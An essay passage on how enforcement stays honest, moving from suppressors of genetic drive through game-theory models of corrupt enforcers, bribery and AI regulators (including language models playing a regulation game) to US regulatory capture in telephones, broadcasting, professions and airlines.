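Price and colleagues thought it unlikely that Sex-Ratio had recently escaped from older suppressors, because its frequency and appearance had hardly changed in 80 years. Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its history in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome* and concluded that it had probably gone through drive, suppression and escape. The preprint of the same title reports that suppressors of the ancestral version still exist in the population, but none stops the current version. It attributes the lack of a new suppressor to a shortage of mutations that could produce one. If that is right, Leigh's majority can be very large and still go without a suppressor for a long time.

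Some breeding experiments also suggest an earlier round of suppression. When researchers bred Sex-Ratio into the Colombian subspecies, most of the sons were sterile, possibly because the Colombian flies lack a suppressor that evolved in the United States and the driver killed all their sperm (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025, *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*).

Ridges and colleagues suggest that the lack of resistance may be temporary, but it has already lasted for hundreds of fly generations. Meanwhile, the driver's harm to its carriers helps limit its spread. *An X-linked meiotic drive allele has strong, recessive fitness costs* (Larner, Price and colleagues, 2019) reports that females carrying Sex-Ratio produced far fewer offspring, mainly when they had two copies.

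The t-haplotype in mice has no known suppressor either. In the similar worked example, 73 per cent of animals would carry at least one copy of the driver. In real mouse populations, between 0 and about 30 per cent do, so something other than suppression and the sterility of animals with two copies must keep it rare.

Suppression may exist in some cases where researchers haven't found it. Price and colleagues had listed a driver in another fruit fly, *Drosophila subobscura*, as stable and apparently without suppressors. *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura* (Lyth, Gill and Manser, 2025) later reported suppression in about 13.5 per cent of wild-derived samples from North African populations.

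Even successful suppression can leave the organism with lasting harm. Many drivers consist of several genes that work only together, and the exchange of pieces between chromosomes can separate them. Drivers in maize, mice, flies and fungi have therefore acquired inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome that no longer exchange pieces with the matching chromosome. Presgraves and colleagues report that harmful mutations build up in these stretches because natural selection cannot remove them one at a time.

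Presgraves and colleagues also attribute other odd features of genomes to past drive. One family of fruit fly drivers has multiplied to between 5 and 12 copies in each of three closely related species but is absent from more distant relatives. Centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that cells use to pull chromosomes apart, do the same job in every species but evolve unusually fast, perhaps because they compete to get into the egg. A suppressed driver decays into useless DNA unless it evolves a new way to cheat, so the organism still carries the remains of the conflict even though suppression may restore fairness.

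### No single policer

When an unlinked suppressor stops a driver, it is still passed to half of the offspring, so it can leave more copies only if the animals that inherit it do better. A policing queen gains more directly, because she replaces the workers' eggs with her own. The suppressor's success is therefore tied much more closely to the organism's than a queen's is to her colony's.

The queen is also a single individual, so her policing ends if the workers kill her. In the flies that Chang and colleagues studied, the X chromosome and both of the other large chromosomes carried suppressors, and the X carried more than one kind. A driver that evolved to escape one suppressor would still be subject to the others. No suppressor controls the rest, and one that reduced its carriers' fitness after the driver had gone would tend to disappear. That makes suppressors easy to replace, but it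 also means that the population may have no defence if the driver returns.

Many separate policers could still be a danger if they colluded, like Hurwicz's three guards who agree to split the treasure. Reproduction makes this difficult for genes, because those on different chromosomes separate at random in each generation, and many on the same chromosome are separated when paired chromosomes exchange pieces. Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, showed that natural selection can favour genes that increase this exchange, because the exchange breaks up groups of genes that cheat together. Courts, voters and rival agencies can also spread policing among many parties, but nothing regularly separates officials who have agreed to cheat.

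## Can cooperation survive when the enforcers cheat?

In game-theoretic models, some cooperation can survive even when every enforcer cheats, as long as the enforcers keep punishing others who cheat and still risk a penalty themselves. Honest enforcement usually leaves the players better off, but it is hard to establish and maintain. In the models with AI regulators, honest enforcement depends mainly on what a regulator earns when nothing goes wrong.

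These models use evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population. Each player follows a strategy, such as cheating while punishing other cheats. Players meet at random, and each receives a payoff that depends on the strategies used in that meeting. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. A population is stable if the few players who use a different strategy do worse than the rest. The players need no foresight, so the same mathematics can describe wasps or officials. However, the results depend on the payoffs that the modeller chooses.

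### Cheats who punish other cheats

Cheating is one way around the second-order free-rider problem, because an enforcer's gains from cheating can make up for what it loses by punishing others. The biologists Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson built a model on this idea, in which players either help or cheat, and either punish cheats or leave them alone. Binghamton University describes the outcome as a division of labour in which altruists let themselves be exploited and, in return, selfish punishers hold down the number of other cheats.

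Cheats can benefit from punishing other cheats because doing so leaves them a larger share of cooperators to exploit, as Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) explain in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Selfish Punishment*, Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson (2007) found that altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, so the punishers tended to be cheats.

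The result holds only if selfish punishers gain more from punishing than they lose by it, and if punishment seriously hurts the cheats they punish. Otherwise, ordinary cheats do better than the selfish punishers and the arrangement collapses.

Eldakar and Wilson took the idea from a study of humans in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheats. It also fits egg-laying wasps that attack other egg-laying wasps. Other modelling supports the idea. According to *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, Rand and Nowak studied the full set of punishment strategies and concluded that punishment is mostly a self-interested defence against competitors.

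### From corrupt enforcers to honest ones

Unlike selfish punishers, police officers and officials hold positions that can protect them when someone catches them cheating. Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán included this protection in a model they called the corruption game. According to *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* (2010), a University of Tennessee release, they concluded that the public has less reason to cooperate without enforcers, and that enforcers have less reason to do their job without some power and corruption.

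Duéñez-Guzmán later revised the model with Suzanne Sadedin, and one table can show both versions. Two cooperators get 2 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. An enforcer loses 0.2 when it punishes a cheat. Punishment takes 5 from an ordinary cheat but only 3 from a corrupt enforcer. In the 2012 version, cooperators who do not punish also give 0.01 to any enforcer they meet. The penalties of 5 and 3 are illustrative, and the other values come from Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's simulations.

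| Payoff to | From meeting a cooperator | From meeting a cheat | From meeting an honest enforcer | From meeting a corrupt enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 1.99 | −1.01 |
| Cheat | 4 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Honest enforcer | 2.01 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Corrupt enforcer | 4.01 | −0.2 | 1 | −3.2 |

If everyone cheats, each player gets 0 and anyone who switches strategy gets less, so cheating is stable. If everyone cooperates and nobody punishes, a newcomer who cheats gets about 4 instead of 2, so cheating spreads.

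Corrupt enforcers can stop that spread. They do well against cooperators but badly against each other, so their share grows only up to a point. With these payoffs, the population settles at about 48 per cent corrupt enforcers and 52 per cent cooperators, with both groups averaging 0.56 per meeting. An ordinary cheat who joined this population would average −0.31 and an honest enforcer 0.47, so neither can spread. Cooperation survives, and everyone does better than they would if cheating were general.

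But the enforcers' privilege has to be limited. If their penalty fell from 3 to 0.5, two corrupt enforcers who met would lose 0.7 each, less than a cooperator loses to one of them. Cooperators would then disappear, leaving only corrupt enforcers, who would average −0.7 and be better off without enforcement. This matches the warning in the Tennessee release that cooperation breaks down when enforcers have too much power.

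Honest enforcement is also stable. If everyone cooperates and punishes, each player gets 2, more than three times the average under corruption. A cheat who joins them gets −1, a corrupt enforcer gets 1, and a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others gets 1.99. Without the tiny reward for enforcers, cooperators who don't punish would do exactly as well as honest enforcers, and could become common by chance until cheating was worthwhile again. In a human society the reward could be funded by a tax, or it could be the higher status that people give to those who stand up to wrongdoers.

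A society can be stuck with corrupt enforcers even when honest ones would serve it better. Making the penalties more equal can change this. Corruption is stable only while an ordinary cheat's penalty exceeds a corrupt enforcer's penalty plus the cost of punishing, which here are 5 and 3.2. If corrupt enforcers also lost 5, ordinary cheats would do better than them, and corruption would no longer be stable. Honest enforcers might then take over, or general cheating might return. When Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin started their simulations with almost nothing but corrupt enforcers, up to 80 per cent of runs ended in honest enforcement. The proportion was highest when penalties were harsh and about equal, and punishing enforcers much more severely than everyone else did not raise it.

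Populations that began with cooperators who did not punish never moved directly to honest enforcement. They moved to either general cheating or corruption, so in this model corruption can be a stage on the way to honest enforcement.

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin also thought the corruption game did not fit human societies. If corruption sustained cooperation, corrupt countries should have less crime and greater wellbeing, but surveys find the reverse. These correlations don't establish the direction of causation, since crime and poverty may also cause corruption. A more direct counterexample is the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who collectively punish free riders without giving any enforcer special power.

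### Bribes and strong authorities

The corrupt enforcers in these models cheat for their own benefit, but officials can also sell protection to other cheats. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) examines how bribery affects a central authority. In its model, groups of five drawn from a population of 100 play a public goods game. Each player can put 1 into a common pool, which is tripled and divided equally among the group. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of the 1 it puts in, so free riders do better, even though everyone gains if all contribute.

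Players can enforce contributions individually or through a central authority. "Peer-punishers" contribute and pay 0.7 to fine each free rider 0.7. "Pool-punishers" contribute and pay 0.7 to a central authority, which fines everyone who has not paid it, including peer-punishers. Other players cooperate without punishing, free-ride, or stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. The new strategy is to contribute nothing and bribe the authority with half the usual fee.

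Without bribery, the authority's supporters take over and cooperation is stable. With bribery, the outcome depends on the authority's fines. If fines are low, peer-punishers make up about 93 per cent of the population in the long run and keep both free riders and bribers rare. If fines are high, fewer than half of players contribute to the common pool. About 35 per cent support the authority, 20 per cent stay out, 19 per cent bribe and 11 per cent free-ride.

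High fines do this damage because they fall on the peer-punishers. When the authority drives them out, nobody is left to punish the people it has let off. In the long-run calculation, the change happens when one supporter's fine exceeds about 25 times the fee, because a player meets any one supporter in only about one game in 25.

Abdallah and colleagues then added players who pay the authority but also punish free riders themselves, much as citizens pay taxes but also bring lawsuits or serve on juries. The authority has no reason to fine these players. They grew to about 96 per cent of the population, and high fines no longer reduced cooperation. In this model, then, a strong authority is harmful only if it suppresses other enforcers. An AI regulator that barred outside researchers from testing models could create the same problem.

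The new strategy can erode because, when nearly everyone punishes free riders personally, a player who stops doing so loses little. The population can then drift towards relying on the authority alone, and bribery returns. Abdallah and colleagues also acknowledged that their model does not explain why people would create a central authority, because the authority made cooperation no more common than peer punishment did.

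The model in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) centres on the loss of vigilance. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, by spending 0.5 to give the other player 1, or cheat, by giving nothing. Both pay an umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines cheats 2, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead. When the other player cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.3, while a cheat loses 1.2 under an honest umpire but earns 0.6 under a corrupt one. Cheating therefore spreads under corrupt umpires until both players cheat and each loses 0.4, when they would have lost nothing without an umpire.

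Players can protect themselves by paying 0.1 to find out whether the umpire is corrupt and withdrawing from the game if they dislike the answer. When all umpires are corrupt, the population settles at three quarters cooperators who check and one quarter cheats who don't. A corrupt umpire then earns money only when two cheats meet, which happens in one game in 16, so it averages 0.05 per game. An honest umpire would collect 0.4 every game, so umpires learn to be honest.

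Once umpires are honest, cooperators have no reason to check them. Those who skip the check save 0.1, and others copy them. When nobody checks, honest and corrupt umpires earn the same, so corruption can return. In a simulation with ten umpires, they were honest a little over two thirds of the time. In larger populations, or when players experiment more, the swings between honesty and corruption can die down and leave a steady level of corruption.

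Honest umpires can return only if checking lowers the checker's payoff by less than about 0.28. Removing this loss entirely doesn't solve the problem, because checking still brings no advantage while umpires are honest, and people can stop doing it by chance. Lee and colleagues conceded that regular cycles of corruption seem hard to find in the historical record, which may mean real societies are closer to the steady version of the model.

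### Bribery in the laboratory

Experiments with people support some of these predictions. In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017) began with a public goods game in which a leader could punish group members who contributed too little. They then let members offer the leader bribes. For each member, the leader could accept the bribe, punish, or do nothing. Members saw how the leader treated them but not others.

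The possibility of bribery reduced contributions to the common pool by 25 per cent. Contributions fell further when leaders had more power to punish, although stronger institutions usually increase contributions in experiments without bribery. According to Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire*, leaders with stronger punishments were about twice as likely to accept bribes. This agrees with Abdallah and colleagues' prediction that bribery can make an authority's strength a disadvantage. Participants who had grown up in more corrupt societies accepted more bribes.

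The researchers tested two forms of transparency as a remedy. In the partial version, members could also see how much the leader had contributed to the pool. In the full version, they could see what every member did and how the leader responded. These measures helped in some conditions, but when leaders had little power to punish and the common pool produced a poor return, contributions fell below the already low level that bribery had caused.

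This finding matters because Lee and colleagues call transparency the main tool against corruption. Their players can act on what they learn by withdrawing from a corrupt umpire, who then loses their fees. Members of a group with a weak leader and a poor pool had less to gain from the information. They may only have learned that others were not contributing, which would discourage them from contributing themselves.

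Bribery is a kind of cooperation. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes corruption as a contest between cooperation at different scales. A leader and a briber help each other at the group's expense.

Enforcers can also favour themselves without taking bribes. In *Self-serving reward and punishment*, Chen, Lian and Zheng (2023) asked participants to reward or punish another person for being generous or selfish. A participant's own payoff rose with that person's in some cases and conflicted with it in others. Participants' self-interest pulled their rewards and punishments away from the levels that people considered legitimate.

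The 25 per cent drop shows that bribery can do substantial damage when an experimenter introduces it and changes nothing else. But laboratory games are short and the stakes are low, so the drop is not an estimate of how much corruption harms a country.

### AI regulators as players

Since 2023, a group of researchers centred on Teesside University in England has built models in which AI regulators are players with their own interests. The results predict what would happen if companies, users and regulators had the payoffs the researchers chose, and are not measurements of real agencies. One reason for using models is that there is not yet clear and plentiful data on the effects of different ways to regulate AI, as Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) note in *Media and responsible AI governance*.

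*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. In the main examples, a safe system is worth 4 to the user and a sale is worth 4 to the developer. The regulator receives 4 in funding when users adopt the system, for instance from a tax on sales. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 when it is cheap and 5 when it is expensive, plus 0.5 for each punishment.

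Regulators in the basic version never do their job in the long run, because they receive the same funding whether or not they work, and working costs money. Larger fines for developers do not help, because idle regulators never impose them. Users adopt unsafe AI if it still has some value to them and adopt nothing if it harms them.

Governments might try to solve this by rewarding regulators who catch unsafe developers. Let x be the share of users who trust AI, y the share of developers who are safe, R the reward, v the cost of punishing and c the cost of regulating. A regulator who works then gains, compared with one who does not,

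x(1 − y)(R − v) − c

The reward depends on 1 − y, the share of developers who are unsafe. In one example, R is 2, v and c are both 0.5 and every user trusts AI, so regulators do better by working only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers behave safely only while more than a third of regulators are working. This can produce a cycle in which unsafe development leads more regulators to work, their enforcement makes developers behave safely, and regulators then stop working because too few developers are unsafe.

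The cycle can end if users trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. An idle regulator then loses its funding, because users stop adopting AI. If all developers are safe and all users trust AI on this condition, a working regulator receives 4 in funding and spends 0.5 on regulation, for a net gain of 3.5, while an idle one earns nothing. Safe development is stable if regulation costs less than the funding that adoption brings and the fine exceeds the developer's cost of safety. If regulation costs 5, even a trusted regulator loses 1, and safe development fails. Users may then miss out on AI that would have been worth using despite its flaws.

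The condition on users is hard to meet because they have to know which regulators are doing their job and have to bear the harm from unsafe AI themselves. A careful user may have no reason to refuse an AI system that helps them but endangers other people. The model also ties the regulator's income to the spread of AI, so it would have to be changed to fit an agency with a fixed budget. Alalawi and colleagues list other omissions, including the race between AI companies and the possibility that a developer moves to a country with lighter rules.

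Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about rewards in *Both Eyes Open*, which models a "regulatory market". In this market, the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators to check whether the companies meet the targets. A high-quality regulator spends 1 unit more on staff and tests than a low-quality one. It catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a low-quality regulator never does. Companies know which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to be safe.

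The study compares two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under "bounty" incentives, a regulator receives 1.2 when it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant" incentives, every regulator receives 1.2 but loses the payment if it fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows what regulators earn when companies behave safely only under a high-quality regulator.

| Payment scheme | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
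|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator deters companies so well that it never gets paid. Regulators therefore let their quality fall, and companies become unsafe again. Under vigilant incentives, a good regulator keeps its payment because nothing has gone wrong, while a poor one loses it. In this example, a payment of just over 1 makes quality worthwhile.

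Vigilant incentives can still fail. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a high-quality regulator misses so many of them that it loses 0.57 on average, and being a low-quality regulator pays better. The government could correct this by raising the payment above about 2.8, but regulators would then slow down companies whose products carry little risk too. If companies are always safe, both kinds of regulator keep the payment, and the low-quality one avoids the cost of being high-quality. Some regulators then grow complacent, as players do in the model of Lee and colleagues.

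The scheme also depends on a government that can find out what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a capable public monitor, and they assume that this monitor does its job. They found that regulatory markets balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did, but the comparison does not address who would police the government.

### Journalists and language models

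Balabanova and colleagues asked where users would get their information. They added a fourth group of players, the "commentariat", made up of journalists and other opinion leaders who also have interests of their own. A commentator can pay to investigate or simply guess. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. If users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when its cost is below

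probability of a wrong guess × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

If guesses are wrong half the time, and the gain and loss are both 1, a commentator will pay up to 1 to investigate.

When commentators investigate developers, safe development can be stable even though regulators stop working, because an unsafe developer loses its sales. When commentators investigate regulators, all four groups can cooperate stably if investigation is cheap enough, the regulator's funding exceeds its costs, and the fine exceeds the developer's cost of safety. Both versions assume that a commentator's mistakes soon become known. That is plausible for a faulty product, but a commentator who overlooks a rare catastrophic risk could keep a good reputation for years.

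In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the researchers also had language models play the three-player game. They gave the payoffs to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Mistral Large, with separate copies of a model playing the user, the developer and the regulator. In single games without information on the regulator's reputation, theory usually predicted that users would trust AI while developers and regulators shirked. But when GPT-4o played the user, it mostly refused to trust AI, and when it played the regulator, it often did its job, especially when the reward for catching unsafe developers was high.

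The two models responded in opposite ways when trust depended on the regulator's reputation. GPT-4o became more cooperative in all three roles, even when regulation was expensive and theory predicted failure. Mistral Large had cooperated without this condition, but with it, its users stopped trusting AI and its developers and regulators stopped complying. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and gradually became less so, while Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

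Language models departed from theory in the four-player game too. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, as predicted. But most regulators shirked even when commentators investigated them, and developers were less safe than predicted.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combined the stated payoffs with associations with real companies and regulators from their training data. Both models are now old, and newer ones may play differently. An agency that used language models to simulate a policy could get opposite advice from two models, as it would have here on whether users should make their trust conditional.

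## Have licensing regimes protected the firms already inside?

Licensing regimes have often protected the firms and workers already in a market, most clearly where newcomers had to prove that the market needed them. Whoever grants licences decides who can compete. But some licensing laws dealt with real dangers, and US regulators and judges eventually opened several markets that earlier regulators had closed.

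### Stigler's theory of regulation

In 1971, the University of Chicago economist George Stigler explained how an industry could win over the state without breaking the law, unlike the cheat in game-theoretic models of bribery, who pays an official to look away. His article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", begins with the state's power to coerce. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, list the four things Stigler thought businesses wanted from this power: subsidies, control over who can enter their industry, rules that hold back competing products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices.

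Stigler thought firms would usually prefer control of entry to a subsidy. A subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains among existing firms. One common barrier is a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a requirement that newcomers must meet.

Customers lose from such a barrier and far outnumber the firms, but Stigler argued that each customer has too little at stake to fight it. Suppose a barrier lets five firms together charge each of ten million customers an extra $1 a year. Each firm gains an average of $2 million, enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while a customer's $1 loss doesn't justify even reading about the rule. Five firms can also agree to split the cost of lobbying, whereas customers are tempted to let others fund a campaign. Politicians therefore hear mainly from the firms, which can offer campaign money,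 jobs and help in getting supporters to vote. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler did not use the phrase in the article. He did not think every industry gets all it wants. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, formalized the argument in a model where the costs of using politics limit what even the strongest group can gain. A politician who helps an industry raise prices also loses support among its customers, and so keeps the price below what a monopoly would choose.

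Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that in the 1930s, US states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks and trains competed most. That could mean the railways had captured the states. But thinly populated states have longer railway journeys and also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so the limits may have reflected safety instead. Carrigan and Coglianese credit this alternative to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Stigler also found that states tended to license larger occupations earlier. Larger occupations have more political strength, but they also serve more people who might need protection. Stigler described these results as "not robust".

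A regulator can close a market because industry has captured it or because it is pursuing its own interests. A captured regulator turns newcomers away because the industry wants it to, while a self-interested one may do so to avoid blame for their mistakes. A self-interested regulator may also license too many trades because licences bring in fees. The Pioneer Institute, a think tank critical of licensing, reports that some US state legislators have opposed reform because they see the fees as an important source of revenue, a motive that would remain even if industry members were removed from licensing boards.

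### Telephones

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the US telephone business. AT&T, which grew out of Bell's company, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, when AT&T faced antitrust action, its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general, offering to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent companies to its long-distance network, and stop buying competitors without federal approval.

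AT&T had therefore drafted the Kingsbury Commitment's limits on itself, and they did not last. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, had argued for years that a single regulated company should serve everyone. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them, and AT&T went back to buying competitors. State commissions often refused to let a second company serve a town. From 1934, companies needed a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to build new interstate lines. For decades AT&T ran about four fifths of the country's telephones.

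AT&T also controlled what customers could attach to their telephones. Its terms of service, which it filed with the FCC, banned any device it had not supplied. One such device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T. An appeals court overturned that decision in 1956, ruling that customers were entitled to use their telephones in ways that helped them and harmed nobody else. In 1968 the FCC applied the same reasoning to the Carterfone, which linked mobile radios to the telephone network, and struck down AT&T's ban altogether.

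AT&T had argued that other companies' devices could damage the network. Such damage was possible, but preventing it did not require a monopoly. In the 1970s the FCC set up a registration scheme under which any manufacturer could sell equipment that met published technical standards.

The long-distance market took longer to open to competition. A small company called MCI applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis, and AT&T objected. The FCC approved the link in 1969 by four votes to three. When MCI began to sell ordinary long-distance calls as well, the FCC ordered it to stop. An appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977, because the agency had never established that a monopoly served the public. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1974, and the settlement broke up the company in 1984.

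The FCC's record is mixed. It protected AT&T for decades, then admitted a competitor, then tried to limit that competitor. AT&T's lobbying is one possible reason the FCC resisted competition. Another is that high long-distance prices helped keep local calls cheap, so state regulators and many households also had something to lose. That is closer to Peltzman's model, in which a politician balances several groups, than to Stigler's, in which one industry gets the regulation it wants.

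### Radio and television

In the early 1920s the US Department of Commerce licensed radio stations and protected whoever had used a frequency first. Courts then ruled that the department had no power to refuse licences or assign wavelengths. In July 1926 Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, stopped enforcing the old claims, and for seven months stations could move onto each other's frequencies. The Radio Act of February 1927 ended this by creating a Federal Radio Commission, which gave free licences to stations it judged to serve the public interest.

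The Commission, which the FCC replaced in 1934, had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths. It became known for withholding licences, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*, a government history. It also created 24 clear channels, on which a powerful station had little competition for its frequency at night, and gave 21 of them to stations affiliated with the national networks.

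Economists have offered two main explanations of the Act. Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that it was a mistake. Congress had assumed that the government must allocate radio frequencies because they are scarce, but land is scarce too, and owners buy and sell it. If the government had created property rights in frequencies and auctioned them, Coase thought, the market would have dealt with interference between stations.

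*Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) agrees about the auctions but argues that Congress did not reject property rights by mistake. In 1926 an Illinois court had already recognised a station's right to the frequency it used, so property rights were a known option, and the senator who wrote the Radio Act said that Congress meant to prevent them. Hazlett thinks established stations accepted public-interest duties in return for government protection from new competitors. Politicians and regulators gained influence over programmes, which the First Amendment stopped them from controlling directly. Stations had good reason to follow regulators' informal wishes, because they had paid nothing for their licences and needed the regulator to renew them.

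If Hazlett is right, the Act served both the industry and the regulators. Harvey Levin, an economist he cites, estimated that about 80 per cent of the profits of stations on the main television band came from holding a scarce licence.

Congress may also have wanted to stop a few owners from controlling what Americans heard. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, found that lawmakers repeatedly raised this worry in the debates of the 1920s. Senator James Couzens feared that one buyer could acquire every station in Chicago. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper, other people could start new ones, but they could not start new radio stations once the frequencies were taken. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences, a rule that established stations had no reason to want because it reduced the number of people who could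 buy them. Moss and Fein accept that private gain may have played some part, and speeches in Congress are weak evidence of the speakers' motives.

In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (2014), Hazlett replied that Congress re-enacted the whole Radio Act in 1934, after seven years of watching how it worked. He took this as evidence that lawmakers had intended the results. The re-enactment does suggest that they found the results acceptable. But it is weaker evidence of their aims in 1927, because legislatures often leave working arrangements alone.

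Whatever the motive, licensing slowed new technology. Hazlett told a Cato Institute forum that about 500,000 FM receivers were in use in 1945, when the FCC moved FM radio to a different band and made them all worthless. FM did not get a fair chance to compete with the older AM stations until the 1960s. At the same event, Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, cited a study that found the agency had delayed mobile phones by 10 to 15 years.

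People had proposed charging for licences since 1927, but licences stayed free for most of the century. When the FCC used lotteries for mobile telephone licences in the 1980s, it received nearly 400,000 applications. Applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on these. Congress allowed auctions in 1993, and the winning bids passed $20 billion by April 1996. Congress at first excluded radio and television from the auctions. It also excluded renewals, so companies that already had licences did not have to bid to keep them.

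### Professions

According to the Pioneer Institute, the licensed share of US workers rose from 5 per cent in the 1950s to at least 20 per cent. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed workers and put the share at 29 per cent in 2013. They found that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without a licence, though some of that difference could reflect skills the survey did not measure.

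Licensed workers may earn more because they do better work or because they face fewer competitors. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to separate the two explanations by studying occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and working hours but reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests that they saw some improvement in quality, but their greater willingness to pay offset only 80 per cent of the rise in prices. On average, licensing reduced an occupation's surplus, the value that workers and customers get from it beyond what it costs them, by 12 per cent.

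Workers bore 70 per cent of that loss, because higher wages made up for only 60 per cent of what it cost them to get a licence. Licensing could still benefit the workers who lobby for it if they are already in the trade, because a grandfather clause often excuses them from the new training. They then get the higher wage without the training costs that later entrants bear.

The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* notes that the estimate provides little evidence about medicine and law, which every state licenses. Customers are also least able to spot bad work in these professions.

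The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners shows how established workers can use licensing against competitors. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. Most of the dentists on the board in those years earned substantial fees from whitening teeth, so they were trying to stop others from doing what they did themselves, like egg-laying wasps that attack nestmates for trying to lay.

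The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ordered the board to stop sending such letters, and the board challenged the order in court. State agencies are usually exempt from antitrust law, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this board was not. The Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the trade it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises its decisions, which North Carolina had not done. The dissenting judges objected that states had put practitioners on medical and dental boards since the nineteenth century, and nobody had thought this made the boards private bodies.

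Those early boards may well have helped patients. Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim studied the licensing of eleven occupations in the Progressive Era, the decades of reform around 1900. In their 2005 paper, they concluded that states adopted the laws mainly because new knowledge and greater specialisation had made it harder for customers to judge a professional's competence. They found little evidence that licensing had generally restricted entry. Mark Anderson and colleagues later compared places that introduced licences for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that the licences reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that licensing can improve quality, because it is based on deaths rather than customers' opinions.

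### Airlines and trucks

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938, controlled which airlines could fly between US states. In four decades it let no new airline join the trunk carriers, the major airlines that had received their routes at the start. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies to enter scheduled service and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the Board's permission, and they charged much lower fares.

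The Board's own officials then helped to end this. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, let airlines cut fares and enter new routes, and he urged Congress to end the Board's control of entry. Congress did so in 1978, and the Board closed at the start of 1985. Neither capture nor an agency's wish to grow explains why a regulator would work to abolish itself.

Trucking followed a similar course, and Peltzman saw part of it while working on President Nixon's economic staff. In an essay collected by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, he recalls a committee that planned in 1971 to allow more competition among truckers and railways. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which would have gained from it, did little. The Republican leader in the House told the committee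 that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan went no further.

That leader, Gerald Ford, became president a few years later and wanted a bill on his desk within 18 months. Within five years Congress had passed everything the committee had proposed. Peltzman thinks circumstances had changed more than Ford had. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was losing billions of dollars on a bankrupt railway. The truckers' superior organisation had protected them only while the cost of that protection was easy to ignore.

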